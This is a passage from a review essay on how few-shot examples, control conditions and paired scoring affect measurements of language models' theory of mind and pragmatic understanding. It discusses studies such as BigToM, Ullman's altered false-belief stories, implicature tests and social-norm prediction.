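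Another control gives the example a wrong label, here by stating that Kofi thinks his net is torn. In a simpler set of picture tasks, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels of 32 demonstrations. The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, so it was evidently using the labels. The smallest, with 2 billion, hardly changed, going from 63.7% to 63.4%.

In a one-shot social test, a drop like this is easy to misread. "Torn" is the wrong answer about Kofi's belief but the right answer about the net itself. A model that then answers "almond milk" may have sensibly inferred that the questioner wants to know what is actually true. In that case, the drop would show that the model pays attention to the label, and would not count against its theory of mind. If the score stays the same, the model may have ignored the example or trusted the wording of the question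 more. Researchers should also compare the right label with the wrong one directly, because a label chosen at random from two options is right half the time.

A third kind of control takes the example from a different social situation. Suppose Mira's aunt gives her a hideous scarf, Mira says it is lovely, and the question is what she really thinks of it. The question is still about somebody's private view, but the story has no unseen change for the model to imitate. If this example helps with Noor's story as much as Kofi's does, and more than the one about Ama's shop, the benefit does not depend on the false-belief plot.

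In an even more useful variation, Kofi watches the monkeys rip his net, so the correct answer is "torn". A model that tracks beliefs should still answer "oat milk" for Noor, who did not see the swap. A model that has picked up the rule "give the latest state of the object" will answer "almond milk".

All these comparisons depend on which example is used, so researchers need to try many single examples and report the spread of results. Wang and colleagues used ten sets of demonstrations for each condition and balanced the labels within each set as far as they could. In their main leg-counting experiment, Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 53.7% after 16 demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the sets. Some of that variation came from randomness in the model's answers, but researchers using only one set could plausibly have reported 40% or 68%. A one-shot test has no other examples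 to average out the oddities of the one it uses. The gap between Kofi's net and Ama's shop therefore means little until the researcher has tried a couple of dozen other stories of each kind.

### Choosing examples without looking at the score

A researcher who tries many examples may be tempted to report the best one. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that this had inflated earlier results. Many studies called their tests few-shot because the prompt held only a few examples, but the researchers had chosen the prompt using a large number of other labelled questions. The paper called this "tuned" few-shot learning, and reserved "true" few-shot learning for cases that use no labelled data beyond the examples themselves.

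They measured the difference with factual questions, such as where Dante was born. For each type of fact, they had about twelve prompt wordings and five examples, and they tested nine models, from a small relative of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. When they chose the wording using only the five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the wording that did best on held-out questions. For most of the models, a wording chosen this way beat a randomly chosen one only about 56% of the time.

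Choosing the example with the best score can create an apparent gain where there is no real one. In another made-up case, each of twenty examples would give a score of 75% in the long run. A researcher tests each one on a fresh set of 200 questions and reports the highest score. That score will average about 81%, which is higher than the score with Kofi's story in the earlier case. To avoid this, the researcher can pick examples at random, or choose the best one using one set of questions and report its score on another.

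### Scoring questions in pairs

The controls so far change the example, but the questions need controls too. A model that always gives the outdated answer, whatever the character saw, gets 100% on a test made up only of false-belief questions, 0% on true-belief controls, and 50% if the test averages the two. Paired scoring, which Gandhi and colleagues used, counts a story as correct only if the model answers both versions correctly, so this model gets zero. A model that guesses at random between two options gets 25% on average, because it has to guess correctly on both versions.

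Pairs are especially important in one-shot tests because an example can push a model towards one kind of answer. Suppose a model gets 60% of false-belief questions and 90% of controls right before seeing Kofi's story, and 90% and 60% afterwards. The false-belief questions alone would show a gain of 30 points, although the average across both kinds of question is 75% both times. The paired score can't be higher than the lower of the two figures, 60%, or lower than their sum minus 100%, which is 50%. It has therefore changed by at most 10 points, in either direction.

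Something similar may have happened in the leg-counting experiment. After 16 demonstrations, the largest Qwen3-VL model improved by 29.4 points on the altered animals but got 6.3 points worse on the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's unreliable counting. Across their five picture tasks, however, the model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones, so in general it did not get worse on ordinary pictures as it improved on altered ones.

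A model can get both versions of every such story right just by giving the new state after "sees" and the old state after "does not see". Gandhi and colleagues included a further control with an irrelevant event: a musician starts playing while Noor is making the drink. Noor should still believe that the jug contains oat milk whether or not she notices the musician, so a model that relied on "sees" would fail this control.

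### Giving people and models the same help

Comparisons with people can underestimate a model, because participants usually read instructions and often do some practice questions, while a zero-shot model may get only the test item. The people who took Gandhi and colleagues' test saw a demonstration first, so the researchers considered one-shot prompts the fairer comparison. However, the participants did not see an example of how to reason, so a model that gets one has more help than they did.

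Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in a study of nested grammar first posted in 2022 that people and language models should get matching help before they are compared. In "The dogs that the farmer beside the gates feeds are hungry", "feeds" has to agree with "farmer" and "are" with "dogs", despite the nouns in between. Earlier researchers had given people instructions and training but tested models zero-shot, and had concluded that the models handle such sentences less reliably than people.

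Lampinen gave DeepMind's model Chinchilla a short prompt containing much less material than the people's training. The model then did better than the people had, and handled sentences nested more deeply than any they had faced. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started. In the original comparison, therefore, only the people had practised the task.

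One objection is that the model has had far more practice than any person. It has read a vast amount of text, while people in a laboratory get only a few minutes of training. On this view, a zero-shot test already favours the model, and adding a prompt makes the comparison more unequal.

The objection is strong when comparing how efficiently people and models learn, because a child masters grammar from a tiny fraction of the text Chinchilla was trained on, and changing the prompt doesn't alter that. It is much weaker when testing whether the model can now handle nested sentences. Experimenters tell human participants what to do, but training on billions of words doesn't show a model whether a particular fragment comes from a grammar test or a novel. A short prompt can provide that context without teaching the model the grammar.

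Social tests raise a further difficulty because models have read so much. Researchers can easily write new nested sentences, but a false-belief story usually has a familiar plot. An example that shows the model what kind of question is coming may also help it recall similar stories and their usual answers. Matching the help is therefore fair only if the test also includes unfamiliar stories and true-belief controls.

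Hu and colleagues cite Lampinen in calling for "species-fair" tests, which allow for differences in what makes a task hard for people and for models. Developmental psychologists have faced the same problem, because some young children who fail the standard false-belief task show signs of understanding belief when the task makes fewer other demands. Putting a task into writing can also add demands. A child watching a puppet look at a closed bag assumes that the puppet cannot taste its contents. In a written story, the sentence "She cannot taste what is in the bag" suggests that the writer had a reason to mention it, and may lead a reader or a model to give too much weight to the label on the bag.

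Hu and colleagues also recommend measuring how people do on the same questions instead of assuming that they would get everything right. Lampinen's reanalysis suggests going further and recording how people do on their first question, before any practice. That score is the natural one to compare with a model's zero-shot result, and the score after practice can be compared with the model's results after examples.

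## Experiments that add examples to social reasoning questions

In BigToM, the source of the story about Noor, a single example raised GPT-4's accuracy on one kind of false-belief question from 53% to 85%. But its accuracy on the matching true-belief controls fell from 86% to 68%.

### Working out a belief from an action

Gandhi and colleagues built the BigToM stories from a causal template. A character wants something, notices the state of an object and forms a belief about it. An event then changes the object, and the character either notices or doesn't. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 filled in this template 200 times, writing one sentence for each part. The researchers made 25 versions of each story by including some sentences and leaving out others, which gave 5,000 questions.

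Testing GPT-4 on stories it wrote may seem circular, so the researchers had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, fill in 30 more templates. GPT-4 scored 86.1% on its own stories and 85.8% on Claude 2's, where it also outscored Claude 2.

The question about Noor requires inferring what she believes from what she saw. Other questions ask what a character will do next, and the hardest ones require inferring a belief from an action. In one of these, a pearl diver called Mei spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it has no pearl, and swims away. The story leaves out whether Mei noticed, but she then dives to collect the oyster, so she presumably still expects a pearl. In the true-belief version, she looks for another oyster instead. Half the stories also state the character's initial belief ("Mei believes that the oyster she spotted contains a pearl").

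The models answered under four prompts: the question alone, the question with an instruction to reason step by step, the question after an example story with only its answer, and the question after the same story with the reasoning written out. The example, about Kofi, is a false-belief story of the easier kind, which involves inferring what he believes from what he saw. The table shows GPT-4's results on the hardest questions, which involve inferring a belief from an action, when the stories did not state an initial belief.

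| Prompt | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| No example, step-by-step instruction | 84% | 54% | 38% |
| One example | 68% | 85% | 53% |
| One example with reasoning | 83% | 75% | 58% |

Because each question has two options, these figures also show how often GPT-4 gave the same answer to both versions of a story. With no example, it got 86% of the true-belief versions right but only 40% of the pairs, so in 46% of stories it must have given the object's current state both times (the oyster is empty). Subtracting the correct pairs from its false-belief score shows that it gave the earlier state both times (the oyster has a pearl) in 13% of stories. After the example about Kofi, it gave the current state both times in only 15% of stories, but the earlier state both times in 32%. The rise in correct pairs, from 40% to 53%, is a real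 improvement. The rest of the change was a shift from repeating the current state to repeating the earlier one. The false-belief score alone would therefore overstate the improvement, because it rose by 32 points while correct pairs rose by 13.

Kofi's story could easily cause such a swing. The correct answer to its question is the earlier state of the net, and the story says outright that Kofi does not see the monkeys. Mei's story does not say what she noticed, so the model has to infer this from her action. If it fails to, it may give the answer that was right for Kofi.

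The other five models' false-belief accuracy on these questions also rose, by between 16 and 41 points, while true-belief accuracy fell for four of them and stayed the same for GPT-3.5. The contrast was starkest for Claude 2, which went from 50% to 89% on the false-belief versions and from 75% to 45% on the true-belief versions. Its paired score barely moved, from 39% to 41%, and the paired score of Meta's LLaMA-65B went from 40% to 38%. Gandhi and colleagues write that one example consistently improved performance across all models and conditions, but this overstates the benefit if paired scores are the measure.

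Some of their other results look like more than a swing, though. On the 30 templates that Claude 2 wrote, the same example raised GPT-4's paired score on these questions from 37% to 84%. Its true-belief accuracy fell only from 100% to 84%, so it had not started giving the earlier state every time. Thirty stories is a small set, but a gain of 47 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the actions in Claude 2's stories were better clues to what the characters believed.

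Claude 1.3 also improved greatly on questions about what a character will do next. With no example, it scored 98% on the true-belief versions and 28% on the false-belief versions, so it mostly predicted actions that suited the actual state of the world. After Kofi's story it scored 96% and 92%, and its paired score rose from 27% to 88%. Kofi's example is about a belief, not an action, so the model must have applied it to a different sort of question. The text did help, because these stories say whether the character noticed the event. Claude 1.3 already used that information quite well on belief questions, with a paired score of 81% and no example. The example apparently got it to use the same information when predicting an action.

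Gandhi and colleagues also tested 20 people, giving each an example and then 40 questions. The participants saw only stories that stated the initial belief, so there is no human score to compare with the rise from 40% to 53%. When asked to infer a character's belief from an action, they answered 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions correctly. The researchers attributed these errors to real uncertainty about whether the character had noticed the change. On true-belief versions of the same type of story, GPT-4 scored 62% with no example. One example lowered this to 57%, further from the human score, while an example with reasoning raised it to 81%.

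Gandhi and colleagues nevertheless discounted the gains from that last prompt, because a model could copy the worked reasoning and change only the names and objects. The reasoning is roughly that Kofi repaired his net, so last night he believed it was sound, and he does not see the monkeys damage it, so his belief stays the same. On paired questions like the one about Noor, GPT-3.5 scored 73% with the bare example and 93% with the reasoning, and it's hard to say how much of that gain is better understanding of belief. But copying was not automatic, since LLaMA-65B fell from 71% to 36% on the same questions when the example included reasoning.

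### More examples, and examples that explain themselves

If one example biases a model towards one answer, a balanced set of examples might correct the bias. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) had already tried this with GPT-3 in *Neural Theory-of-Mind*, using ToMi, a collection of computer-generated stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test. They gave the model up to 24 examples, half about true beliefs and half about false ones. GPT-3 never scored above 60% on questions about what characters believed, where guessing would score 50%. With the same numbers of examples, it scored 90% to 100% on questions about where an object had been or was now.

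Using more than four examples did not substantially improve results. GPT-3's accuracy on true-belief questions rose until it had four examples and then declined. Sap and colleagues think it peaked because the model tended to give the object's latest location. Even balanced examples therefore seem to have changed the model's bias towards particular answers more than its ability to tell true-belief stories from false-belief ones.

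GPT-3's performance also levelled off on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about people's motives and reactions. It reached 55% with up to 35 examples, more than 30 points below people, and gained only one point between 10 examples and 35. It often mixed up who the question was about. When Aubrey babysits Tracy's children to earn extra money, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next, GPT-3 answered that Tracy would save up for a vacation. Gandhi and colleagues later criticised both SocialIQA and the previous test for ambiguous questions, which may explain some of the gap.

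The examples Sap and colleagues used contained answers without reasoning. Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, thought this was why the examples had helped so little, and wrote two that included reasoning. In one, Anne makes lasagna in a blue dish and leaves, and Ian eats it and refills the dish with spaghetti. The reasoning given is that Anne did not see this, so she does not think the dish contains spaghetti. In the other, some girls put ice cream in the freezer and go to bed, and it melts during a power cut. The answer in both examples is "no".

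Moghaddam and Honey tested four OpenAI models on 16 short stories from brain-imaging research, running each story 20 times. GPT-4 got nearly 80% right with no examples. An instruction to think step by step added about 10 points, and adding two examples to that instruction raised its score to 100%. The same combination raised text-davinci-003 by 20 points to 83% and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 41 points to 91%. People averaged 87%, but they had 18 seconds to read each story before the question appeared on a new screen, so they probably had to answer from memory.

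GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain partly reflects a change in how it answered. Without examples, most of its errors were replies that the story did not give enough information, which the researchers marked as wrong. Two examples that reach a firm conclusion would discourage such replies even if the model already understood the stories.

Gandhi and colleagues objected that all the questions need much the same reasoning, so an example that spells it out may make the test so similar to the prompt that success no longer requires theory of mind. Moghaddam and Honey had already given two reasons to doubt that the model was just copying. In some of their stories, the character misses the event but can see its result on arriving, so a model that copied the reasoning about Anne would get them wrong. GPT-4 got every story right, including these. It also can't have just copied the word "no", since some of the correct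 answers are "yes".

Moghaddam and Honey also tested examples that had nothing to do with beliefs. They took the stories that each model had failed without examples, four for GPT-4 and six for text-davinci-003, and added worked examples of other kinds of reasoning to the prompt, including some about photographs and some about the consequences of an event. Scores rose with these examples too. They concluded that the examples elicit step-by-step reasoning in general, not a particular argument about belief.

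This is a fair reply to the charge of copying, though it rests on very few stories, and the photograph examples are a weak control. In one of the photograph stories, an architect has a photocopy of a floor plan made before somebody added the kitchen door, and the question is whether the photocopy shows the door. The photocopy preserves an outdated state just as an outdated belief does, so a model could apply the same rule to both. Also, if worked examples about other matters help with questions about belief, the improvement shows that GPT-4 answered these stories better when it reasoned at length, but shows little about whether it learned anything social from the prompt.

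### Understanding an indirect answer

Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and Juan says, "I have to work." He means no, and linguists call this unstated meaning an implicature. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models can work out implicatures in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, using 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies "yes" or "no".

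For most models, the researchers completed each exchange with both "which means yes" and "which means no", and counted the model as correct if it gave the right version a higher probability. These probabilities were not available for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so those two had to write "yes" or "no" instead. For each question, the researchers drew new examples at random from a separate set of 118 exchanges, and they averaged the results over six wordings of the prompt.

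The main comparison was between models with different kinds of further training. Some had none. BlenderBot was trained on conversations. Flan-T5 and T0 were trained on many tasks, with one instruction for each dataset. The last group, which includes several OpenAI models and one from Cohere, was trained with a separate instruction for each item.

| Further training | Model | No example | One example | Five examples |
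|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 | 57.7% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| None | Cohere base model | 58.5% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| Conversations | BlenderBot | 53.4% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per dataset | T0 | 55.6% | 47.8% | 47.0% |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 | 60.8% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| One instruction per item | Cohere command model | 60.2% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| One instruction per item | text-davinci-002 | 70.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
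| One instruction per item | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% |

People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would give 50%. T0 and Flan-T5 both did worse when given one example. Ruis and colleagues did not find this surprising, because developers train such models specifically to work without examples. GPT-4 was close to the human average without examples and barely improved with them.

The most useful comparison is between the two Cohere models, because the command model is the base model with further training. Their scores differ by less than two points with no example and by almost ten points with one. From the zero-shot results alone, the further training would seem to have hardly mattered for implicature, but the command model had evidently learned something from it that the zero-shot test did not reveal.

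Ruis and colleagues thought it unlikely that a single exchange had taught the model to understand hints. They suspected that, without an example, it had trouble weighing "yes" against "no", for instance by favouring one word regardless of the exchange. To test this, they repeated the experiment with random labels on the examples, and performance did not get worse. This fits Min and colleagues' earlier finding that the pairing of questions with answers often matters little. The check covered only the Cohere command model and text-davinci-001, and the latter had gained just 0.4 points from one correct example, so there was almost no gain for random labels to remove. The result for the Cohere model is still quite convincing, because an example that may be wrong about what Juan means helped as much as a correct one.

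Examples with reasoning had mixed effects here too. When Ruis and colleagues wrote out the reasoning in all five examples, GPT-4's score rose from 82.0% to 86.5%, level with the average person, while text-davinci-001's fell from 74.5% to 67.3%. In one test question, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it," which is meant to imply that there is a bus. GPT-4 got this wrong in all six wordings after five plain examples, but right in five of them after examples with reasoning. In one answer, it wrote that the speaker must be implying that a bus exists but might not be dependable, an inference that none of the examples could have supplied.

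### Comparisons on newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and few studies seem to have directly compared zero-shot with few-shot prompts on newer ones, at least for social tasks. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that few-shot prompting generally appears to raise theory-of-mind scores, and Hu and colleagues list it among the factors that seem to make a significant difference. But both reviews draw on studies, including Moghaddam and Honey's, of models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier.

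The closest recent match is StorySim, a program that Getachew and Saparov wrote for *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025). It generates stories that no model can have seen. Characters move between rooms for 100 events, and each can see where another goes only when they are in the same room. The model then has to answer a question such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The model also answers a matching question about where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were both in the room with her. The answer depends on the same event but not on anyone's thoughts. In the 2026 version of the study, models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 did much better on the question about events than on the one about beliefs.

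Getachew and Saparov also gave three worked examples to the Qwen3.5 models, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in February 2026. The scores were about the same as without examples. The smallest model gained 6%, but with 100 stories that could well be chance. The prompt already explained who could see what and that the story contained enough information to answer, so the examples had little left to clarify. If the difficulty is keeping track of eight people over 100 moves, three solved stories would not help much.

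Getachew and Saparov tried other prompt changes on older models, with equally modest results. Most of the twelve wordings they compared made no significant difference, and neither did asking GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 to reason step by step. GPT-4's most common error was to reply that it did not have enough information, despite the assurance in the prompt. Examples might have helped with this error, as they did for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

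Results for sarcasm are more varied. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, asked small open models whether clips from American sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy were sarcastic. They tested the models with no examples and with two, one sarcastic and one sincere. They report F1, a score that penalises both missed sarcasm and false alarms, averaged over the sarcastic and the sincere clips.

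| Model | Stand-up, no example | Stand-up, two examples | Sitcoms, no example | Sitcoms, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B (text) | 48.5 | 46.7 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio (text and sound) | 35.6 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (text and pictures) | 35.0 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (all three) | 56.3 | 60.1 | 62.2 | 65.2 |

Qwen2-Audio's 18-point gain in F1 on the stand-up clips also came mostly from a change in how it used the two labels. A model that gives every clip the same label gets an F1 of about 35 here, roughly what Qwen2-Audio got without examples. Li and colleagues also report the average share of sarcastic and sincere clips that each model labelled correctly, which is 50% for a model that uses only one label. Qwen2-Audio's average rose from 50.7% to 53.9%. The two examples led it to use both labels, but it was still only slightly better than chance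 at choosing the right one.

LLaMA 3 showed the reverse pattern. Its F1 on the stand-up clips fell slightly, while the share of clips it labelled correctly, averaged in the same way, rose from 53.7% to 56.0%. The examples apparently made its answers favour one label more but also made them slightly better informed. Only Qwen2.5-Omni improved on both measures for both sets of clips, by three or four points. All four models did better after Li and colleagues trained them on labelled clips, which brought Qwen2.5-Omni to 80.3 on stand-up and 70.1 on sitcoms. The clips therefore contained evidence of sarcasm that the models could learn to use, but two examples were not enough to teach them to find it.

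A prompt can also improve a model's answers to social reasoning questions without including any examples. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave models a short summary of a theory of how people understand one another. One summary covered the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume a speaker is trying to cooperate, and look for a hidden meaning when the literal one would be unhelpful. The test had 520 questions about irony, metaphor, polite lies and other indirect language. With Grice's theory in the prompt, all the models did better than with a plain question or an instruction to reason step by step. The largest gain over the better of those two prompts was 9.6 points, for Microsoft's phi-4. GPT-4o scored above the human average.

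Naming the theory without explaining it raised the larger models' scores by one to three points. The name gives no solved problem to imitate and no hint about which option is likely, so the models must have drawn on what they had already learned about the theory, or about the sort of question it applies to. Such reminders don't always work. The 2025 review cites a study in which telling ten models to reason about the ability under test did not improve their theory-of-mind scores, and sometimes lowered them.

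Some researchers leave out examples on purpose. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) does so on the grounds that zero-shot tests measure a model's latent ability. The Cohere models give reason to doubt that assumption, because the latent difference between them became visible only when they were given an example.

Newer models may already do so well on easier tasks that an example can't improve their answers. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers for an object that had moved while she was away. In every condition, GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where she had left it, including when the story revealed where the object really was. GPT-4o assigned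 that container 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. An example could have improved GPT-4o's answers, but researchers would need a harder test to find out whether one helps GPT-5.

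## Zero-shot social reasoning compared with people

By April 2023, GPT-4 did so well on several standard psychological tests of theory of mind that a worked example in the prompt could hardly have helped. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five such tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA2-70B and 250 people. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories" about situations such as white lies and double bluffs. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories. On false beliefs, the people and all three models made almost no mistakes.

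To check for memorised answers, the researchers wrote new items with the same logic as the published ones but different characters and objects. GPT-4 did about as well on these, so it was probably not repeating answers from its training data, though the new stories still had familiar plots. The models had a little more help than "zero-shot" suggests, because they answered each test in a single chat where they could see the earlier stories and their own answers. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the early irony items than on the later ones.

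Faux pas was the only test on which GPT-4 did worse than people. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 could tell that such remarks were hurtful. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it replied that the story did not make this clear, which was marked wrong because the only accepted answer was "no". When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. It could evidently work out the answer, but gave it only when the question allowed for some doubt.

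LLaMA2-70B was the weakest model on the other tests, yet it beat people on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions. In every story, however, the correct answer was that the speaker did not know. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that they did, or gave no clue. They gave these to the models and 900 more people. GPT-4's answers varied across the three versions, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the remark suggested that the speaker knew or gave no clue, so it probably did well earlier because it assumed by default that the speaker didn't know. When there was no clue, GPT-4 said it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

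### Predicting what people find appropriate

Later models have predicted everyday social norms more accurately than most participants in a US study. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to do 37 things in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each participant rated 50 of the 555 combinations on a scale from 0 to 9. In May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating of each combination. Its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were typically closer to them than any participant's own ratings were. In August, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of the participants by the same measure, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

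These models were predicting the average rating, while the participants were giving their own, so the models' better scores don't show that they understand norms better than nearly everyone. Suppose half the participants give singing on a bus a 2 and the other half give it a 6. The average is 4, so a model that answers 4 is exactly right, while every participant is two points off, including those who know that opinion is divided.

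Each combination had about 40 ratings, and the median standard error of the averages was 0.32, which implies that the real ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or two points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, participants who gave their own opinion would typically be about 1.6 points from the average, however well they knew what others thought. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to ask people to predict the average too.

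Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting how they think society sees the behaviour, not what they like. That is plausible for fighting at a job interview but less convincing for swearing in a bar, where a rating may well reflect the participant's own taste.

The models had nevertheless learned a great deal about American conventions. A general ranking of behaviours, with shouting ruder than reading, would not have made them so accurate, because many behaviours are fine in one place and rude in another. Some of their errors were odd. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72, and 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43. The church ratings may differ because people were thinking of a prayer book, while the model's prediction reflected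 reading something like a novel. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

### Small changes to familiar stories

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. He argued that we must either accept that such models have theory of mind or doubt the tests psychologists have long used with people. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected this choice. He argued that a test can be valid for people and still tell us little about a machine, because we may have good reason to think the machine gets its answers differently.

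Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on slightly changed versions of Kosinski's stories. In one of the originals, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside it and reads the label. When asked to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman then made the bag out of transparent plastic and mentioned that its contents were visible. Sam should now believe that it contains popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

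GPT-3.5 answered a second question differently. The prompt said that Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag, and the model had to complete a sentence about what she loved eating. It gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure on this question too, but later found that an extra space between two sentences in his prompt had made "chocolate" the more likely answer.

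GPT-3.5 also predicted that Sam would believe the label when she couldn't read, and even when she had filled the bag with popcorn herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket, but in an altered version it predicted that Mark would think so too.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that can answer a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply, although its score is about 99%. This is a good argument, but a failure on an altered story is only good evidence that a skill is missing if the change has not made the story harder in some other way. Most people would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, and we don't conclude that they can't multiply.

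Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested 15 models on six sets of questions without demonstrations. The best model scored 96% on stories about the behaviour of two triangles and a circle, but on faux pas stories no model did as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Half of the faux pas stories were controls without a faux pas, so a habit like LLaMA2-70B's would not have helped much. Another set combined Kosinski's stories with up to four altered versions of each, based on Ullman's changes, and some true-belief controls, which Kosinski had not included. The models did worse on the altered versions, and Shapira and colleagues concluded that they were relying on shallow rules.

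### Seeing, recognising and believing

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of Shapira's transparent-container questions right. Guessing would have given 50%, so they must have been following the label. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) investigated why by adding a few words at a time to the stories. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. The table shows how often the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly across 14 such stories, with 20 attempts at each.

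| What the story adds | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference. Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 failed mainly because it did not infer that people who look at a transparent container recognise what it holds. The sentence about recognising the label is almost identical to the most successful one but helped far less, so GPT-4 was not just responding to an extra sentence or to the word "recognises". GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most successful wording, so it must have had other problems too.

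The experiment shows that other details in the story could stop GPT-4 from following the label. It is a weaker defence of GPT-4's theory of mind, because that ability includes working out what people know from what they can see, which young children can do. Stating that Anna recognises the ice cream also comes very close to stating what she believes, so the model has little to infer.

A better defence is that people also find some of the altered stories difficult. Strachan and colleagues gave versions of them to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations, though the models did worse. People may have failed because they recognised the usual plot and gave the usual answer, or because they didn't think about what transparency implies. Either way, researchers can't assume that a change is trivial just because it looks trivial to them.

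### Do reasoning models do better?

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Much of this training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether such models cope better with Ullman's changes in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Because his stories had been public for years, they wrote new ones, with two questions for each of seven changes. They gave full marks for a correct answer with a sound explanation, and half marks for a near miss or a self-corrected answer.

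Anthropic's Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning switched on and 7 with it off. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini each scored 9. The reasoning models did well when the container with the misleading label was transparent, the change that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed to handle.

No model fully solved the stories in which somebody moves an object between transparent containers, or from the top of one thing to the top of another. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. The expected answer is that Adu will see the flower on the suitcase when he returns, but Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

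De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they could not picture the room. Claude's remark fits Ullman's objection at least as well, since Claude recognised a plot and gave the answer that usually goes with it. The question itself may also partly explain the failures. Adu has no reason to expect the flower to have moved, so he might well turn to the chest before noticing the suitcase. The researchers tested only models, and without human answers to these stories, it is hard to interpret a score of zero.

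They think that reasoning makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of social reasoning. They draw on earlier work by Yue and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve in some attempts. Claude's answers with reasoning switched off seem to fit this view. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it as containing shoes. Claude said that Jake would believe the label, but when asked why, it apologised, changed its answer and explained that Jake had put the toys there himself.

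Claude's correction of its answer after being asked "Why?" is not very strong evidence of a hidden ability. The question can suggest that an answer is wrong, and Claude took it that way, telling the questioner that they were right to ask. With only two plausible answers, a model that abandons the wrong one will give the right one. A more direct test would be to give a model without reasoning training many attempts at each story and count the stories it solves at least once.

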